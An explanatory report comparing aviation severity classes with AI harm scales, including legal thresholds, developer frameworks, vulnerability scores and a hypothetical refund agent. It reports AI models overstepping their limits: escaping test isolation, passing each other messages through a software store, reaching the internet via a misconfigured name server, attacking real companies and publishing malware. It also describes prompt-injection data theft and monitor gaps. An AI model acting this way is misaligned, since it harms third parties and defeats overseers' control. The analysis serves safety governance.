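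| Attack | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4 | Closest failure | Class as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False aircraft trigger an advisory | 6.1, medium | 6.0 | False advisory | Major |
| Resolution advisories switched off | 8.2, high | 7.1 | Missing advisory | Hazardous if the crew doesn't notice |

Both scales rank the disabled advisories above the false aircraft, but the agreement is partly luck. A CVSS base score combines the damage to a system's information and availability with the difficulty of the attack, whereas aviation rates severity and difficulty separately. CISA rated the false aircraft as a complex attack and the disabled advisories as a simple one. If those ratings were swapped, the version 3.1 formula would give 7.4 for the false aircraft and 6.9 for the disabled advisories, reversing the order even though the danger to the aircraft would be the same.

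The swap is more plausible than it sounds, because CISA says in its notice that both vulnerabilities have high attack complexity, which contradicts the rating behind the 8.2 score. However, Longo and colleagues found that disabling the advisories took little expertise, which supports the rating.

Assigning the aviation classes also takes judgement. When the attack switched the advisories off, the cockpit display showed the change of mode. If the crew notices the change, the attack resembles an ordinary loss of the system. The FAA allows such a loss about once in 1,000 flight hours, the rate normally associated with minor effects. But if the crew misses the change, the effect is hazardous.

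A 2006 accident in Brazil suggests that the higher class is wiser. The pilots of an Embraer jet didn't realise that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, and their aircraft collided head-on with a Boeing 737, killing everyone aboard the 737. Maggard reported that some applicants and some FAA certification offices were still wrongly rating an unnoticed loss as minor or as having no safety effect.

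The FAA tolerates far higher failure rates for a missing advisory than the usual 1 in 10 million for a hazardous effect, because pilots also look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart. But it does not let applicants use these protections to justify a lower severity class. This makes the rating more useful for security, because an attacker can stop pilots from seeing other aircraft by choosing a cloudy day.

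Rating a false advisory as major may be too lenient if the attacker repeats it. In simulator trials by Smith and colleagues, the attacked safety system was switched off in 38% of cases, a figure that covers all three systems, not just TCAS II. A crew that turns off TCAS II after several false alarms will get no instruction from it when a real aircraft approaches. A random fault could have the same result, but an attacker can keep causing false alarms until the crew turns the system off.

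A false advisory can also take an aircraft towards other traffic. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated attacks on the planned successor to TCAS II, using flight paths from real aircraft. The attacks moved aircraft an average of 590 feet off course. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a deviation of that size would use up more than half the gap if it was mostly vertical. The attacker had little control over exactly where the aircraft went, which makes a deliberate collision harder to cause but does not rule out an accidental one.

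### False alerts over Washington

CISA described the vulnerabilities as unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory. Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and public tracking data. The alerts affected ten aircraft over three hours. Eight received resolution advisories, and three broke off their landings.

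The reconstruction provides good evidence against faulty equipment, since aircraft from two manufacturers reported an intruder at the same fixed altitude. A transmitter on the ground fits the data better than a real aircraft. The team then reproduced the suspected method in a shielded enclosure. The method relies on how TCAS II treats older transponders and is simpler than the one in the 2024 tests.

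*Unknown Target* goes too far in presenting the Washington interference as evidence of a cyberattack. According to a US House committee letter, the FAA had traced it to anti-drone equipment the Secret Service was using near the approach path. *Unknown Target* accepts that such equipment could produce the same pattern. The data show that a transmitter can cause false advisories on aircraft in flight, but they are weak evidence of anyone's intentions. CISA's reassurance now looks unconvincing, even though the Washington signals apparently involved a different vulnerability from the two in its notice.

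The incident supports the case for one scale. The crews received false advisories whether the source was an attacker or a badly placed government device, so a safety engineer could class that effect without waiting for the investigation. The incident also illustrates the fleet objection, because a class based on any one aircraft leaves out the strain on controllers handling all of them.

Nobody is clearly responsible for fixing the false-aircraft problem. The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted in 2024 acknowledged it but saw no need to act, because it affects any equipment that follows the standard. The standard requires TCAS II to accept every correctly addressed message, so a manufacturer that added a strict check on its own could make its equipment ignore real aircraft. CISA listed no remedy for false aircraft. It said a newer transponder or the successor system would fully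 fix the other vulnerability, but in September 2023 the FAA had not yet certified any successor equipment, and European rules did not allow it.

### Messages from the ground

Like TCAS II, the system that pilots, airlines and controllers use to exchange text messages relies on the radio signals it receives being genuine. These messages include clearances to fly a particular route or altitude. In its September 2026 report on aircraft communications, GAO found that outsiders could intercept or forge them because of weaknesses in authentication, encryption and protocol design. In one of GAO's examples, a forged message cancelling a clearance could delay a flight or create a safety problem.

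An aircraft manufacturer can classify the effect of a forged clearance like any other threat condition, but it has much less control over the level of threat. The display can reject a garbled message, but it can't verify the sender of a message that carries no proof of origin. Ghazanfari and colleagues list digitally signed instructions and mutual authentication as defences, and both need new equipment or software on the ground as well as in the air. The FAA's proposed rule covers the design of airplanes, engines and propellers, so it would not require changes to ground systems.

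Skaves had warned the committee in 2017 that the mismatch between aircraft and air traffic control would become more of a problem as the two gained electronic connections. He said it was tolerable at the time because they had few. GAO also found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all radio-related threats in real time. Better detection might have shortened the Washington incident. *Unknown Target* describes a method for locating the source using data that aircraft already broadcast. Data from two of the affected flights were enough to narrow it to an area of about four square kilometres.

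GAO made nine recommendations, including a plan to strengthen authentication for the messaging systems. The Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf. Until the FAA carries out that plan, crews can confirm a message by voice, but this helps only if something about the message makes them doubt it.

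## Which severity scales for AI harm exist, and what do they trigger?

Each of the main AI scales does only part of what aviation's severity classes do. California and the European Union define serious harms in law, mainly to decide what developers must report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind link safeguards to levels that mostly describe what a model can do, rather than how bad the result would be. Security teams score individual weaknesses to decide which to repair first.

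Several of the scales below have no rating for a July 2026 break-in that OpenAI called the most severe event of its kind it had seen. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the models left each other messages in an internal store of software components and reached the internet through it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that they obtained a limited amount of private data.

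### Harm thresholds in law

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of behaviour:

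- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The cause therefore affects the rating, whereas aviation rates only the effect. If AI agents at a thousand companies made the same ordinary error and destroyed $2 billion of records, the loss would exceed the money threshold. It would probably not be a catastrophe under California's definition, though, because no model attacked anybody or escaped control.

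Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they choose the safeguards themselves. The law gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, count only if they lead to death or injury.

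The July break-in might still have qualified, because California also counts incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Somebody would have to decide whether messages in a software store meet that test. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to assign a severity class to an attack before anyone has attempted it.

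*California SB 53* (2025) covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation.

The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for what it calls a serious incident. One death is enough, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. So is serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives a deadline for the first report of each kind of harm:

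| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines reflect urgency more than severity. A developer has five times as long to report a death as a failed power grid, presumably because the authorities can still limit the damage from the grid failure. The July break-in looks most like the five-day category, although it's less clear whether the duty covers an unreleased research model.

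The code also requires signatories to define risk tiers, state which risks they will accept, and hold back any model that exceeds those risks. Each developer writes its own tiers, so in practice company policy determines which safeguards each tier triggers.

### Developers' tiers of capability

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and new protections are therefore needed.

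OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is rated High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model rated High for hacking can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. Without human guidance, a model rated Critical can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

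If OpenAI rates a model High for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons, it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to the public. It must protect any High model from theft during development. If the High rating is for hacking, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misconduct before staff use the model on a large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have protection in place during development, and it must halt work until it has specified what protection would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

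OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The crash of an airliner with 180 people aboard would be classed as catastrophic in aviation and would exceed California's threshold of 50 people, but it would fall well below OpenAI's. OpenAI set its threshold this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it uses other measures for smaller harms. If an agent wiped one company's accounts, the harm would be far below both California's threshold and OpenAI's.

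OpenAI has a second set of tiers for legal purposes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. These tiers cover risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, much like California's threshold. The financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the first set's, but the top two tiers for hacking and for biological weapons have nearly the same wording as High and Critical. The tiers therefore measure a model's ability and are only loosely connected to the amount of harm.

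The Critical level had its first real use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached it for hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

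Besides causing delays, the rating led OpenAI to add monitoring that, by the company's estimate, uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Some evidence suggested that the safeguards worked. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July break-in, with the usual safeguards turned off, the earlier model tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

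However, OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the level, defined the protection it needed and judged that protection good enough, all in less than four weeks. AI Lab Watch's earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An applicant for aircraft certification has to meet objectives that someone else set before the project began. OpenAI's framework has nothing comparable to aviation's security assurance levels, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% met the required standard or fell just short.

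The July break-in exposed a different weakness in rating models by ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. If safeguards depend on how capable the developer thinks a model is, a model that is more capable than expected will be poorly guarded. An aircraft manufacturer can also underestimate an attacker, but that does not change the severity class.

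OpenAI has since described a second basis for choosing safeguards, the stage a model has reached. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, lists the stages as research, use by staff and use by the public. According to 日本時事新聞, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet depend on the model to behave well. When staff use the model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company depends more on the model's training and on automatic filters. After public release, the company also investigates suspicious users. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

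The layers are a form of defence in depth, and OpenAI has already needed them. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured name server, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

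A model's stage roughly indicates what it could damage, which brings OpenAI's approach a little closer to aviation's. But the stages don't rank harms. A model that staff use to edit source code is at the same stage whether it could ruin a test file or the whole product.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has traditionally assigned its levels to safeguards. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed a higher AI Safety Level, with stricter rules for security and release. Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from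 what it wanted the whole industry to do.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company adds protection against theft of the weights and reviews a safety case before public release.

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, recommended that Anthropic reverse part of version 3.0. It also found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. The lack of an outside check matters more than the lack of numbers, which EASA also gave up on for attacks. The FAA must agree with an applicant's severity classes, while AI developers largely rate their own models.

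OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be difficult.

### Scores that put repairs in order

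CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that CISA used for the collision-avoidance flaws, also covers AI products. A score of 9 or more is critical. The product's maker usually assigns the score, and a public database may add its own. The score alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, but many organisations use it to set repair deadlines.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in its Copilot assistant, a CVSS score of 9.3. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant leak the recipient's data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The published score describes the flaw itself and is the same for every company, but the flaw could do far more damage where the assistant can open every contract than where it can read only published brochures. Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances.

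OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, has been developing a version for AI agents. In version 0.5, from 2025, the analyst rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The analyst then averages the total with the CVSS score and adjusts the result for whether attackers are known to use the flaw. The average has an odd effect. If an agent with a total of 5 had a flaw as bad as EchoLeak, and attackers were already using it, the result would be:

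(9.3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.15

The flaw would seem less severe than its CVSS score indicates, although the agent's autonomy can hardly have made it safer. Adding points for autonomy would avoid this, but many scores would then cluster near 10.

Microsoft also grades flaws in AI systems on a four-step scale from low to critical. For prompt injection, the grade depends mainly on what an attacker can do to somebody else and whether the victim has to take part. Stealing another user's data without the victim clicking anything is among the most severe cases, while getting the model to write something odd that only the attacker sees is among the least severe. This scale is closer to aviation's because it starts from the effect on a person. But the grade is still used to decide on repairs, and Microsoft generally issues security updates for flaws in the top two grades and may leave the others for later.

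Jailbreaks are harder to score, because there may be no faulty line of code to repair. Anthropic noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, and proposed one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that Anthropic had explicitly modelled its proposal on CVSS and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a rating system. The system rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how broad they are in scope and how easy they are to use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

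Rating ease of use separately from the attacker's gain resembles aviation's separation of difficulty from severity. But the gain is still an ability, and the harm depends on who uses it and against what. A common scale also wouldn't by itself make anyone act on a rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors complained that AI companies listen to outside testers but set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies, so he knows the process firsthand but is an interested party.

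### Labels for incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions to help governments describe AI incidents in the same way. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI incident has led to harm. A serious incident involves much the same harms as in the EU's definition, and a single death is enough to qualify. An AI disaster, the most severe class, disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Unlike aviation's classes, this one takes account of scale. The OECD's labels impose no duties unless a government writes them into law.

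Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has people label reports in a public database of AI incidents. They separate cases of tangible harm from near misses, where harm was imminent but did not occur, and from issues, where the risk was less immediate. The labels trigger no required action, but they are useful for research because near misses are often more common than accidents and can have the same causes.

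OpenAI's disclosure procedure, announced in September 2026, sorts incidents by how much work they need. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, often involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI might therefore disclose that a model uploaded a harmless image without permission well before it discloses a break-in like the one in July. Readers can't infer how serious an incident was from how quickly it was disclosed, although the schedule is reasonable for getting the facts right. OpenAI also grades incidents by severity internally, but its public governance framework does not define the grades.

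### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Who assigns them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Effect on an aircraft and the people aboard | Five classes | Manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | Required protection and assurance |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model's capability | High and Critical | OpenAI | Safeguards before release or during development |
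| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability, matched to safeguards | AI Safety Levels | Anthropic | Stricter security and release rules |
| Google DeepMind | A model's capability | Critical Capability Levels | Google DeepMind | Added security and a safety case |
| California SB 53 | Risks and incidents involving frontier models | One threshold for catastrophic risk, plus listed incidents | Developer, under state law | A published framework and incident reports |
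| EU AI Act and code of practice | Harm that has occurred | Serious incident, with deadlines by type of harm | Developer, under EU law | Reports; the code also requires developers to set risk tiers |
| CVSS | A flaw in a product | 0 to 10 | Maker or database | Order of repairs |
| OWASP, version 0.5 | A flaw in an agent | 0 to 10 | Analyst | Order of repairs |
| Microsoft | A flaw in an AI system | Four grades | Microsoft | Order of repairs |
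| Frontier Model Forum | A jailbreak | CVSS-style rating | Not settled | No agreed duty |
| OECD | Harm, or the potential for it | Hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | Whoever adopts the terms | None by itself |
| CSET | A reported event | Harm, near miss, issue | Trained annotators | None |

### Do different raters agree?

The best numbers on scoring consistency come from CVSS, which has many experienced users. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 of them and found inconsistent answers even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of the participants later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Some of those changes may have been small, since a tenth of a point can move a flaw from high to critical. But because the same people changed their ratings, differences in training or employer can't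 explain all of the inconsistency.

EchoLeak was rated critical rather than high because of one judgment. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the analyst decides whether an attack can affect anything beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw, and Microsoft decided that this one could. If another analyst disagreed but kept every other rating the same, the score would be 8.2. This judgment is particularly hard to make for an agent. When an assistant reads a poisoned email and then opens a confidential file, one analyst might treat the file store as a separate system and another as part of the assistant. Version 4 instead has separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems, but the analyst still has to decide where one system ends.

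The scales made specifically for AI are newer, and little published evidence shows whether different raters agree when they use them. Gleave and his co-authors found that companies already contest the severity of jailbreaks that testers report. The company may know more about its other safeguards, but it also has a reason to prefer a lower rating. Capability levels also leave room for disagreement. OpenAI sets them using test results, expert opinion and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and another group could weigh the same evidence differently.

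## Can the harms of an AI agent be sorted into severity classes?

A company can sort the harms of an AI agent into severity classes if it knows the agent's job and what each of the agent's tools can change. The harms of a general-purpose model are much harder to classify, because people use it in ways its developer never considered. The harms of an agent are also much harder to classify if it has a tool that can do almost anything, such as unrestricted internet access.

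### What makes aviation's classes workable

Aviation's severity classes work partly because of what aircraft are like and how governments regulate them. The table compares an aircraft with a general-purpose model and with an agent that has a fixed job and a fixed set of tools.

| | Aircraft | General-purpose model | Agent with a set job and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of functions | Fixed in the design | Open, since users find new ones | The company can list what each tool does |
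| Boundary | The aircraft and the people aboard | None | The agent's permissions, as long as they hold |
| Effects defined in advance | Yes, in regulators' guidance | No agreed definitions | The company can write its own |
| Main kind of harm | Injury and death | Many kinds | Usually several |
| Accident experience | Decades | A few years | Little for most jobs |
| Who settles disputes | The regulator | Mostly the developer | Mostly the company using the agent |

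Some of these conditions matter less than they seem to. The European Union's railway agency consulted the industry and found no list of safety-critical railway components (ERA, 2017). Railway engineers could manage without one because they classify functions first and then work down to the equipment. A company could likewise classify what its agent does before examining every piece of software involved.

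The variety of harms is a bigger obstacle. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a system for checking agents' behaviour, divides the possible consequences into ten kinds, including financial loss, physical injury, emotional harm, damage to reputation and unfair treatment. Aviation's common measure is danger to life, which doesn't help to compare a leaked medical record with a lost payment.

Lack of experience makes severity harder to judge for some harms than for others. The loss from a wrong payment of $10,000 is clear without an accident record, but it is much harder to predict what happens to a person who follows an agent's bad advice for months. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives severity ratings to typical agent failures, but describes them as its authors' own unvalidated judgements. Where the consequences depend on the setting, the ratings assume a typical high-stakes one.

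Without a regulator, the company has to settle disputes itself. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risks of agents, has the head of the business line set an impact score from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersign it. Its example of a 10 is direct write access to a trading system. The second signature is useful, but both people work for the company that wants to use the agent, whereas the FAA doesn't sell the aircraft it certifies.

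### A deployment can have a class, but a model can't

An aircraft part's severity class depends on what the part is used for. In civil aircraft, according to *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012), an item takes its development level from the most demanding function it serves. The same type of processor could therefore need a higher level in a flight display than in a reading light. Likewise, if an AI model drafts birthday greetings in one company and approves payments in another, the two deployments should get different classes.

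*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) follows this approach. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, such as how far harm could spread, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and how sensitive its data are. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, whatever its average. One example is an agent that only advises people. It averages only 1.42 but is rated high risk because it works with regulated data. Liu et al. want companies to repeat the assessment whenever the agent's abilities, tools or setting change.

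This scoring can easily go wrong, as it does for payments. The rubric reserves the top score for agents with "full transaction execution authority". The worked example covers agents that make purchases and payments, yet it scores them 1 for authority, the score for an agent that can only read or advise, and scores their actions as fully reversible. They are therefore rated medium risk, but a 3 for authority would have made them high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results.

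A more concrete approach is to work out the worst thing each tool could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses this method and grades what an agent did on a scale from L0 to L6. L0 means no harm, and L1 means that a safeguard blocked the attempt. A change that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it isn't. An effect on anyone else is L4, and giving someone new access is L5. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending a secret to a stranger and then deleting the evidence.

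The tests used a simulated office with 24 email, calendar and file tools. Only ten could change anything, so a ten-line table was enough to show the worst severity level each tool could reach alone. This is good evidence that a company can make such a list for an ordinary office agent.

The list also revealed a harm that the usual test missed. Hidden instructions succeeded against an older model, GPT-4o mini, in 40% of 55 runs. After a filter removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, the measured success rate fell to zero. But in one run the agent sent the attacker's message in a calendar invitation instead. The usual test covered only email, while Owiredu-Ashley checked every tool that could reach the attacker's address.

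The order of the levels is questionable, though. Deleting a user's only copy of an important file is L3, but sending a stranger a harmless calendar invitation could be L4. The scale also doesn't account for quantity, so a leak of one address gets the same level as a leak of a million.

Three AI models graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions and matched the program's levels in 86% to 97% of cases. Agreement was much higher than among CVSS users, but the task was easier because half the runs contained no harm and 79 of the 94 harmful ones were L4. All three models gave the escalating chains L4 instead of L6, apparently because they graded each chain by its single worst action.

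### What varies between industries

*Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012) describes how industries differ in what they class and how they class it. European space standards have four levels instead of five, and the US military standard MIL-STD-882 also has four, according to IEEE's *Hazard Severity*. According to slides from ETR2017, a French summer school on real-time computing, engineers in aviation, rail and space start by classing a function, while those in the car industry start with a safety goal and those in nuclear power start with the facility.

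Some industries, such as railways, emphasise how often a failure may happen, while others, such as space programmes, emphasise how bad it would be. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues regard the difference as mostly one of presentation, because each industry pairs every level of severity with the highest probability it will accept, so either can be looked up from the other. Attacks on AI agents don't happen at a steady rate, so this pairing doesn't work for them, and a scale for agents has to start from severity.

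Car engineers combine the severity of a hazard with how often drivers are exposed to it and whether the driver could control the situation. The slides give the example of headlights that fail on an unlit road at night, where much depends on whether the driver can stop somewhere safe. A company might similarly lower an AI agent's class because employees could reverse its mistakes. It is safer to class the harm as if nobody intervened, because an attacker can choose the conditions, such as an unlit road or a weekend when no employee is watching.

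### How can one ladder hold different kinds of harm?

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars, puts its four kinds of damage on separate ladders. Each runs from negligible to severe, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) applies this to headlights:

| What happens | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
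| The headlight goes out unexpectedly | Major | Negligible | Major | Negligible |
| The driver can't switch it on | Moderate | Negligible | Major | Negligible |

The operational rating is major in both cases because the driver has to take the car to a mechanic. The safety rating is more severe in the first case because the light might go out on a dark road.

Keeping the four ratings separate preserves this difference, but doesn't produce a single class. One solution is to use the highest rating as the overall class, as *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) does in adapting the car method to grid-storage batteries. Both headlight faults then become major because of the trip to the mechanic, and the class no longer reflects the extra danger of a sudden failure. In the standard's risk matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces, an easy attack has a risk value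 of 4 out of 5 if its impact is major and 3 if it is moderate. The two faults would get different values on safety alone, but both get a 4 when the highest rating is used.

Another solution is to convert every harm into money. A company can then add up the harm from ten small leaks and compare it with the harm from one large theft. Governments already put a money value on a prevented death when they weigh the costs of a new rule. However, an average price works badly for privacy. A leaked home address might do a few dollars' worth of harm to most people, but it could lead to the death of someone hiding from a violent former partner.

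Using the highest rating across several kinds of harm still requires comparing them, but hides the comparison. Somebody has to decide how large a financial loss belongs in the same class as a death. MIL-STD-882E, for example, puts a single death in its top category together with a loss of $10 million or more. Any scale with several kinds of harm contains judgements like this, and people can dispute them more easily if they are stated openly.

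For AI agents, the best compromise is probably to set the class by the highest rating and keep the separate ratings on record. The main weakness of this rule is that several serious effects together never raise the class to severe. An analyst can partly correct this by considering the effects together, as with two minor effects on the same flight.

### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen equipment to 2,000 customers. Its AI agent reads incoming email, looks up customer records and issues refunds to the card that paid for the order. Employees write all the replies, and the agent can't send messages. Each customer has one order, worth $150, that the shop could still refund.

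The draft scale below has five classes. Its safety column roughly follows the aviation scale. In the money and privacy columns, the limit on harm rises a hundredfold with each class, though these limits are illustrative. The overall class is the highest one reached in any column, and harm to anyone counts, including strangers.

| Class | Safety | Money lost | Private details exposed | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
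| 1 | No effect | None | None | No customer notices |
| 2 | Discomfort | Up to $1,000 | Up to 10 people | Some customers wait |
| 3 | Distress or minor injuries | Up to $100,000 | Up to 1,000 people | The business stops for a day |
| 4 | Serious injury or death of a few people | Up to $10 million | Up to 100,000 people | The business stops for weeks |
| 5 | Many deaths | Over $10 million | Over 100,000 people | A region loses an essential service |

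A harm condition is an effect the agent could have, whatever the cause. It is the counterpart of a failure condition on an aircraft.

| Harm condition | Class at first | Change | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds an order that nobody returned | 2, for $150 | It refunds all 2,000 orders | 4, for $300,000 |
| The agent opens a record it doesn't need | 1, since nothing leaves the shop | It may now send email to anyone | 4, for 2,000 people's details |
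| The agent files away an email that needed an answer | 2, since a customer waits | The shop now sells medicine, and the email reports a contaminated batch | 4, for possible deaths |

The refunds show why classing one action at a time isn't enough. Each refund is small, and a manager who looked at just one might see nothing odd. At one a minute, the agent would refund every order in about 33 hours, less than a weekend. The shop might get some of the money back from honest customers, but it can't count on that. The analyst should therefore class the largest total loss that a single cause could produce, which here is the value of all the orders.

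Permission to send email raises the agent's second harm condition by three classes because the agent can now send customer records out, even though the model and the records are the same. The analyst should also check for less obvious ways for records to leave, like the calendar invitation in Owiredu-Ashley's tests. For example, if the refund tool let the agent write a note to the customer, the agent could reveal one customer's details to another even without email.

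In the medicine example, the setting alone changes the severity class. The agent has the same tools, but somebody's life may now depend on messages in its inbox. The shop's managers may not notice the change, because nobody has altered the software.

Suppose the company that makes the agent also sells it to 499 similar shops, with a million customers between all 500. An attacker's instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so the attacker could trigger $150 million in wrong refunds, or leak a million people's details if the agents can send email. Either would be class 5. Each shop could still rate its own agent as class 4, because no shop can lose more than $300,000. Only the maker can classify the combined effect, so both the maker and the shops need to make an assessment.

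The draft scale has gaps too. It has no column for discrimination, so if the agent refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, each refusal counts only as a small loss. The privacy column puts one leaked address in class 2, even if it belongs to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The shop usually doesn't know which customers are in danger, so once the agent can email anyone, a cautious analyst would put the leak of a single address in class 4, since an attacker might want that one address. This would put many ordinary customer service agents in class 4, which some companies will find excessive.

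### Testing the scale on Anthropic's incidents

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on 30 July. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

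Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords or other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

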